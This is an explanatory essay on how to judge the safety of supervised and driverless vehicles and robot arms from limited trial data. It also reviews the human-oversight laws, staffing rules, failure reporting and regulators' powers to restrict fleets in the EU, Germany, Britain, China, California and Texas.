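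The same problem is worse for a vehicle with a person watching it. In an invented example, a fleet drives a million miles with safety monitors and has one injury crash. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.8 per million miles, so the fleet looks almost four times safer. The company then replays every takeover in simulation and finds that nine would have ended in an injury if the monitor had done nothing. Without monitors, the fleet would have had ten injury crashes, more than twice the human rate. A company that wants to remove its monitors needs the estimate of ten, which depends on how realistic the simulation is.

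### Taking the person out of the vehicle

Waymo published numbers of this kind when it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. They covered 6.1 million miles, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel and 65,000 with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and Waymo estimated by simulation that 29 more would have happened if the operators had not taken over. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause a severe injury.

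This was unusually open because it revealed how much work the operators had been doing, but it could not settle the safety question statistically. By the rule of three, 6.1 million miles without a serious injury are consistent with a rate of up to 0.49 per million miles, about five times the human rate that Waymo now uses for Phoenix. Waymo therefore also had to rely on its engineering tests, and it began in a familiar area with wide streets and little rain. The later record suggests that it judged correctly in that area.

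Aurora started driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after about three million supervised miles. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the true death rate could still have been as high as about 75 times the national average. Aurora relied mainly on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for one. Aurora said the truck did not need the observer to drive safely. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about the software, but it does mean that PACCAR, whose own reputation was at stake, was not yet ready to rely on Aurora's safety case.

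Tesla had published much less when it began offering some rides in Austin without a monitor in January 2026. Its main safety figures compare miles per collision under FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars, with broader averages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that safety under this system depends on both the software and the driver's ability to watch and intervene, and that companies seldom compare themselves with similar cars and drivers. These figures may be good evidence for the safety of the car and driver together, but they can't support removing the driver.

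Miles per collision is also an awkward measure because equal increases don't prevent equal shares of crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash prevents half of crashes, while going from 750,000 to a million prevents a quarter. Later events in Austin are mildly reassuring, since other drivers hit the robotaxis in both of the crashes without monitors that EVwire described. But outsiders would need the driverless mileage and the number of takeovers to judge the decision.

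### The limits Waymo restored in 2026

Companies sometimes have to reverse such decisions. Waymo opened freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, and over the following year it or its regulator repeatedly restricted where its cars could drive.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymos in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
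| 20 April | An empty car detects floodwater on a 40 mph road, slows down and drives on | Waymo excludes more roads and weather conditions |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| Late May | Extreme weather hits several cities, and some cars drive into flooded areas | Waymo suspends all service in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio |
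| 1 October to 9 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eleven times | California bars driverless Waymos from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |

The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected that the water might be impassable, so the fault lay in its response. Waymo had no software fix yet, so it changed its maps and weather rules on the day of the incident. These changes were quick to make, but they work only if Waymo can predict where water will collect. About a month later, Waymo suspended service in the four southern cities (SFist, 2026).

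Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over the construction-zone fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes it to cars failing to recognise the zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The new software recognised the zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a zone. This assistance could help a car leave the zone, but the car might already have passed a worker at speed. According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, while Sataua dates the gradual return of rides from late July.

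The incidents resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

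Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Its freeway driving thus returned from help on request to continuous supervision. To have the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

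On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall for closed lanes still has no final fix, so for now Waymo is keeping the vehicles off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal. Waymo had finished updating the software to fix that fault on 6 November.

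### What the average did not reveal

A serious local fault can have little effect on an average over 271 million miles. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't appear in Waymo's crash statistics. The benchmark excludes freeways, so it would not have covered them anyway. Even if each incident had seriously injured someone and Waymo had counted them all, its total would have risen from 3 to 14, still 76 percent below the 58 expected with human drivers.

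The lack of injuries is only weakly reassuring. If each incident had the same independent chance of injuring someone, eleven without an injury would be compatible with a chance of up to about 24 percent. The actual evidence is weaker still because several cars entered the same closure together, so the incidents were not all independent.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, while the state called them recurring. Waymo could support its description by publishing how many closed lanes its cars had encountered. Eleven errors in a hundred closures would be far more alarming than eleven in a hundred thousand. But seven cars making the same mistake in one day suggests a shared cause, and the eleven events in the autumn, after thirteen in the spring, suggest that the first repair was incomplete. On that evidence, the regulator was right to act before anyone was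 hurt.

The ban and the 95 percent figure can both be justified, since the ban concerns freeways with road crews and the figure concerns city streets. A company can reasonably reduce supervision on roads where it has a long record and keep a person at the wheel on roads where it doesn't. It also needs to count near misses and broken rules by type of situation, because these accumulate much faster than injuries.

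### Testing robot arms with few trials

Developers of robot arms face the same statistics with much smaller numbers. A person often has to reset the scene after every attempt, so many comparisons rest on 10 to 50 trials. An arm that completes 20 tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 14 percent. (The rule of three gives 15, because it is slightly too high for small samples.)

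If a new policy succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts and the old one in 14 of 20, the result is only weak evidence that the new one is better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 24 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 90 and 70 percent, a developer needs about 60 trials of each policy. For a difference between 90 and 85 percent, the developer needs nearly 700 of each.

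Running a few trials, looking at the result and continuing if it is unclear makes false findings more common. A nominal 5 percent rate of false findings rises to about 14 percent if the developer checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, offer a test that lets the developer declare a winner or continue after each pair of trials, while keeping the overall chance of a false finding below a chosen limit. It needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier methods of this kind.

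Careful procedure matters as much as the formula. The developer should start both policies from the same arrangements of objects, and should alternate between the policies so that a change in the light or a worn gripper affects both. The person who judges success should not know which policy is running.

These methods compare how often robots finish their tasks, but a robot can finish a task unsafely. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips as instructed but crushes the chips. A simple success count would include this task, and would also include one where the robot passed someone a cup but gripped their hand too hard. The developer should therefore score harmful contact, dropped objects and human takeovers separately from success before an operator goes from watching one arm to watching five. If none of these events occur in 300 supervised tasks, their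 combined rate is probably below 1 percent. For an arm that does 200 tasks a day, that could still mean up to two events a day, which might be acceptable if the arm is dropping towels but not if it is dropping knives.

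## What the law requires of human oversight

A law can require a named supervisor, a control that stops the robot, a minimum number of staff or a staffed telephone line. It can also leave staffing to the developer and require evidence of safety before deployment and reports of failures afterwards. Most places combine several of these.

| Where | Robots covered | Human oversight required | Start date |
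|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High-risk AI systems | People who can understand, monitor, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| European Union | Autonomous mobile machinery | A supervisor who can remotely stop the machine or move it to safety | 20 January 2027 |
| Germany | Driverless vehicles | A technical supervisor who can approve manoeuvres and switch off the vehicle | July 2021 |
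| Great Britain | Driverless vehicles | A licensed operator responsible for detecting and handling problems | Act passed in May 2024; full start planned for late 2027 |
| China | Fully autonomous taxis | At least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles | December 2023 (trial guidelines) |
| California | Driverless vehicles | Trained remote staff, and an emergency line answered within 30 seconds | April to July 2026 |
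| Texas | Driverless commercial vehicles | A support specialist whom emergency crews can contact | 28 May 2026 |
| United States | Small drones | A pilot or observer who keeps the drone in sight, unless the regulator waives this | August 2016 |

### A person who can stop the robot

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behavior, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. The article sets no success rate or response time. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

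A person can have all these abilities and still fail to prevent harm. The operator in Uber's Tempe crash had training, a brake pedal and the authority to use it, but was watching a television show. Article 14 also requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and its surroundings. A regulator could therefore argue that a stop control is ineffective if the danger develops faster than anyone can react.

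Few working robots will come under Article 14 directly. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the whole product, and one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I requires an outside body to assess the product. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), software that only improves efficiency or convenience usually doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure could endanger people.

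The AI Act's list of product laws has two sections, and Article 14 applies directly only to products under Section A. For Section B, the European Commission has to write similar requirements into each product law. Road vehicles and aircraft were in Section B from the start. In July 2026, the EU also moved machinery, which includes most factory, farm and delivery robots, to Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU did this because applying both the AI Act and machinery law to the same machine might have created overlaps. Article 14 still applies directly to some other robots, such as a surgical robot that counts as a medical device.

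The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's new rules for machinery must also apply from August 2028. Systems already on the market generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that retrains its robots every week will need to know whether a newly trained policy counts as such a change.

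The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) has its own oversight requirement, due to apply sooner, from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a *supervisory function*, through which a person receives information remotely and can give a few commands. The supervisor may stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its movement and working area directly or through cameras. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations and must not operate when the function is inactive.

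The regulation defines this supervision as non-permanent, so nobody has to watch all the time. An inspector can easily test whether a farm robot stops when its connection fails, but it is much harder to test whether the robot will alert the supervisor in every dangerous situation, because those alerts depend on what the software detects.

### A named person or a licensed company

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a *technical supervisor* for every driverless vehicle. This person can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres remotely, but doesn't have to watch continuously and may look after several vehicles. The vehicle has to propose manoeuvres and supply the data for judging them. It must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and, if the manoeuvre would endanger someone, enter a minimal risk condition instead.

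American companies describe a similar veto, but German law requires one. Such a veto would not necessarily have prevented the school bus error in Austin, since a vehicle can veto only what it recognises as dangerous.

A German ordinance of 2022 requires technical supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. The qualification may help them understand a fault, but it has little to do with recognising a school bus's stop arm. California's training rule fits the work better. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets a company assign a request only to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the same rules to commercial services.

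California also requires remote assistants to hold a driving licence and remote drivers to have held one for three years. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accepts foreign licences, so the work can take place abroad, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he was working on a bill to set standards for remote helpers' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. He also urged federal regulators to investigate the companies' practices. His inquiry had found that companies were choosing their own latency limits. But the Austin error suggests that location is a poor substitute for measured accuracy.

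Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible instead of one employee. A vehicle that travels with nobody in charge aboard needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. In vehicles where someone aboard may have to take over, that person is largely immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, and so is less likely to become a moral crumple zone. In 2025, the government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

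American drone regulators have proposed a similar change. Under the Part 107 rules, in force since 2016, a pilot or observer must normally keep a small drone in sight, and one person may not fly several at once. Companies need a waiver or other approval to fly farther. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108, a set of general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. A company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators to monitor automated flights and intervene when necessary.

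An observer who can see a drone may notice it drifting towards a road even if its navigation has failed. A coordinator looking at a map depends on the position the drone reports, so a navigation error could send the drone off course and also hide the problem from the coordinator. Rules for such flights therefore need to address common-cause failures as well as which supervisory roles are required.

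### Staffing ratios and working hours

Trial guidelines issued by China's Ministry of Transport in December 2023 require taxis with lower levels of automation to carry a driver or safety officer. Fully autonomous taxis may use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees, but there must be at least one officer for every three vehicles.

In the earlier example of a help centre, 70 helpers were enough for 3,000 robots. A ratio of one helper to three robots would require 1,000. Unless they also watched the robots, each helper would work for about three minutes an hour, and people struggle to pay attention when so little happens. But the extra staff would be useful in a surge. If requests tripled, each of the 1,000 helpers would be busy for only about nine minutes an hour.

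A fixed ratio of helpers to robots can become too high or too low. If better software cut requests for help to a tenth of their current number, the company would still need 1,000 helpers. If a faulty update left 40 percent of the robots needing a remote driver at once, one person for every three robots would be too few.

An agency can revise a ratio more easily than a legislature can. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill that would let Washington, DC's Department of For-Hire Vehicles set ratios, limit remote operators' hours and require them to hold driver's licenses. The bill would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles. It would give ride-hailing drivers, and contractors who maintain the vehicles or their chargers, the right to bargain collectively, which federal labor law generally does not give independent contractors.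 Bargaining might improve working conditions, but the city would still need data on request rates and waiting times to choose a sensible ratio.

California sets no ratio for remote assistants. Each company has to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants to have available. This lets companies adjust staffing to how much help the software needs, but a description doesn't show that there will be enough people in a blackout.

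A regulator could instead limit waiting times, but a monthly standard could miss long delays during a surge. Suppose the centre with 70 helpers had to answer 98 percent of each month's requests within 30 seconds. It could meet that standard even if robots waited about 20 minutes for much of a six-hour blackout, because the delayed answers would make up only about 1 percent of the month's requests. The regulator would need a separate standard for surges, which companies could show they meet in an exercise.

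California's limits on working hours cover few remote staff. Remote drivers of heavy commercial vehicles may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but the California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers may not drive more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break. A tired remote driver can also hit someone, so this difference is hard to justify.

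### A service that people can reach

Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless vehicles in California have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, and remote staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Officials can also order vehicles out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

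The legislature ordered these changes in 2024, but they were not yet in force during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. They took effect three days before the Fourth of July traffic jams. The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, not to clearing the area, so officials have to use this power before a crowd traps the vehicles.

California requires a company to answer a firefighter within 30 seconds, but the state's section on remote assistants sets no deadline for answering the vehicle itself. The company may take much longer to tell a robotaxi whether it can enter an intersection. Texas requires companies to tell emergency crews how to contact a fleet support specialist, who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* does not limit how long the specialist may take to answer.

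The California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid rides, also requires a passenger safety plan explaining how passengers can contact the company and get a timely, complete response. On 14 August 2026, its staff approved Waymo's updated plan, which let the company expand its service into more of northern and southern California and use a new vehicle, the Ojai. Staff had first requested more information about protecting riders during major disruptions and preventing children from riding alone, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

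San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the power outage as an example. It also wanted local governments to have a say in whether robotaxis came to their communities. The agency's taxicab advisory committee warned of lost jobs and competition from a service with less local regulation. Waymo replied that the commission had already rejected local vetoes, which would create a patchwork of rules. Most of the 29 supporting responses came from organisations, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups for blind people. Supporters generally expected safer roads and better access to transport.

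Staff ruled the protests out of scope and left driving safety to the DMV. But the DMV had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the outage. So neither agency considered what the outage implied for San Diego's trolleys in its approval, although the DMV can still restrict the service.

### Reports of failures

California changed its reporting rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies used to report *disengagements*, cases in which a test vehicle left autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. They now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and mileage during both testing and commercial service. They also report hard braking during testing. The new reports include more detail, such as whether a stopped vehicle blocked an emergency crew.

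The definition of an immobilised vehicle excludes most long waits. It covers a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. Most of Waymo's long stops during the power outage ended with the car driving on by itself, so a company would not have to report similar stops as immobilisations. The definition of a system failure requires a malfunction, so it may also exclude cases where every part works but the software misjudges the scene.

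A wrong answer like the one in Austin would probably not appear in these reports either, but the police might still record the violation. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company must forward the notice to the DMV within that time, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly notes that the notice carries no set penalty and that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The regulator may therefore depend on the company to report its own violation.

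Federal crash reports have gaps too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says that most companies do not report mileage, so no one can calculate a crash rate, and that there is no clear standard for which incidents they must report (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). Markey's planned reporting requirements could help if they covered helpers' interventions and errors. Kevin Mullin's proposed standards on emergency crews are in a separate House bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

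### Evidence before deployment

California requires a safety case before it permits a commercial service. For remote assistance, the safety case must cover what triggers a request, response times, what the helper sees, how the company trains its staff, and the average and maximum latency. The company must also describe how it tested the vehicle with those delays. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the safety case.

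The company must also complete a minimum number of test miles, first with a safety driver and then without one. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, a light vehicle that covers 50,000 miles without seriously injuring anyone could still have a rate of up to 60 serious injuries per million miles. That is nearly 300 times the rate of 0.21 that Waymo uses for human drivers in its cities. Driving the minimum can expose common faults, but most of the evidence for safety has to come from the rest of the safety case.

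Britain's Act instead sets an outcome, requiring the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a sensible goal, but nobody can verify it with road tests before deployment. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 600 million miles without a death to show that it matched even the average driver, and presumably more to match a careful one. The same problem affects the numerical targets that EU regulators suggest. Regulators therefore need companies to report honestly after deployment, and the Act makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold safety information.

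Texas requires much less evidence. A company must state in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also state that they meet federal standards and are registered and insured. If the application is complete, the state must approve it, and the authorisation never expires. Officials can check such an application quickly, but it consists mainly of the company's own claims.

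Federal vehicle standards cover the vehicle's equipment, and many assume a human driver. On 30 July 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA, cleared Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without a steering wheel, once it has state and local approval. NHTSA's proposal to let robotaxis operate without brake pedals was still pending at the time. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that the old standards did not anticipate vehicles that drive themselves, and promised that NHTSA would act as a "cop on the beat". Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had offered "no data behind the promises".

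Passengers who aren't supposed to drive have little use for a steering wheel and pedals, but without them a safety monitor can't take over in the usual way and a firefighter can't get in and drive the vehicle away. The remote stop and emergency override then have to work more reliably, so a regulator who allows the manual controls to be removed should also examine the evidence that these replacements work. A House proposal from early 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require such evidence nationally by making developers prepare a safety case.

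### Powers to restrict a fleet

No test before deployment can settle how safe a fleet is, so safety depends heavily on how quickly a regulator can act afterward. California's DMV used to have only two formal penalties, suspending or revoking a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet. It can now limit the number of vehicles, their hours, and the roads and weather in which they operate. It can also require a test driver or support person aboard in certain conditions, which restores continuous supervision only where the evidence of safety is weak.

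The DMV may restrict a fleet immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning that severe injury is substantially likely before the DMV can finish an investigation. It used this power in November 2026 to ban driverless Waymos from freeways. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has corrected the problem.

Texas has required authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles since 28 May 2026 and accepts complaints from the public, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Police can still enforce traffic law, and any citation goes to the company. The DMV can suspend an authorisation immediately if a company fails to update its paperwork, but before suspending it for a vehicle that is endangering the public, the department must notify the company and give it reasonable time to fix the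 problem. The company certifies the repair itself. If it fails to certify the repair and then appeals the penalty, the state must hold a hearing within 60 days of the final determination, or the penalty lapses.

This procedure protects companies from hasty or mistaken decisions, but it can leave a known hazard on the road while the company works on a repair. The Texas DMV could not have imposed a freeway ban as quickly as the California DMV did.
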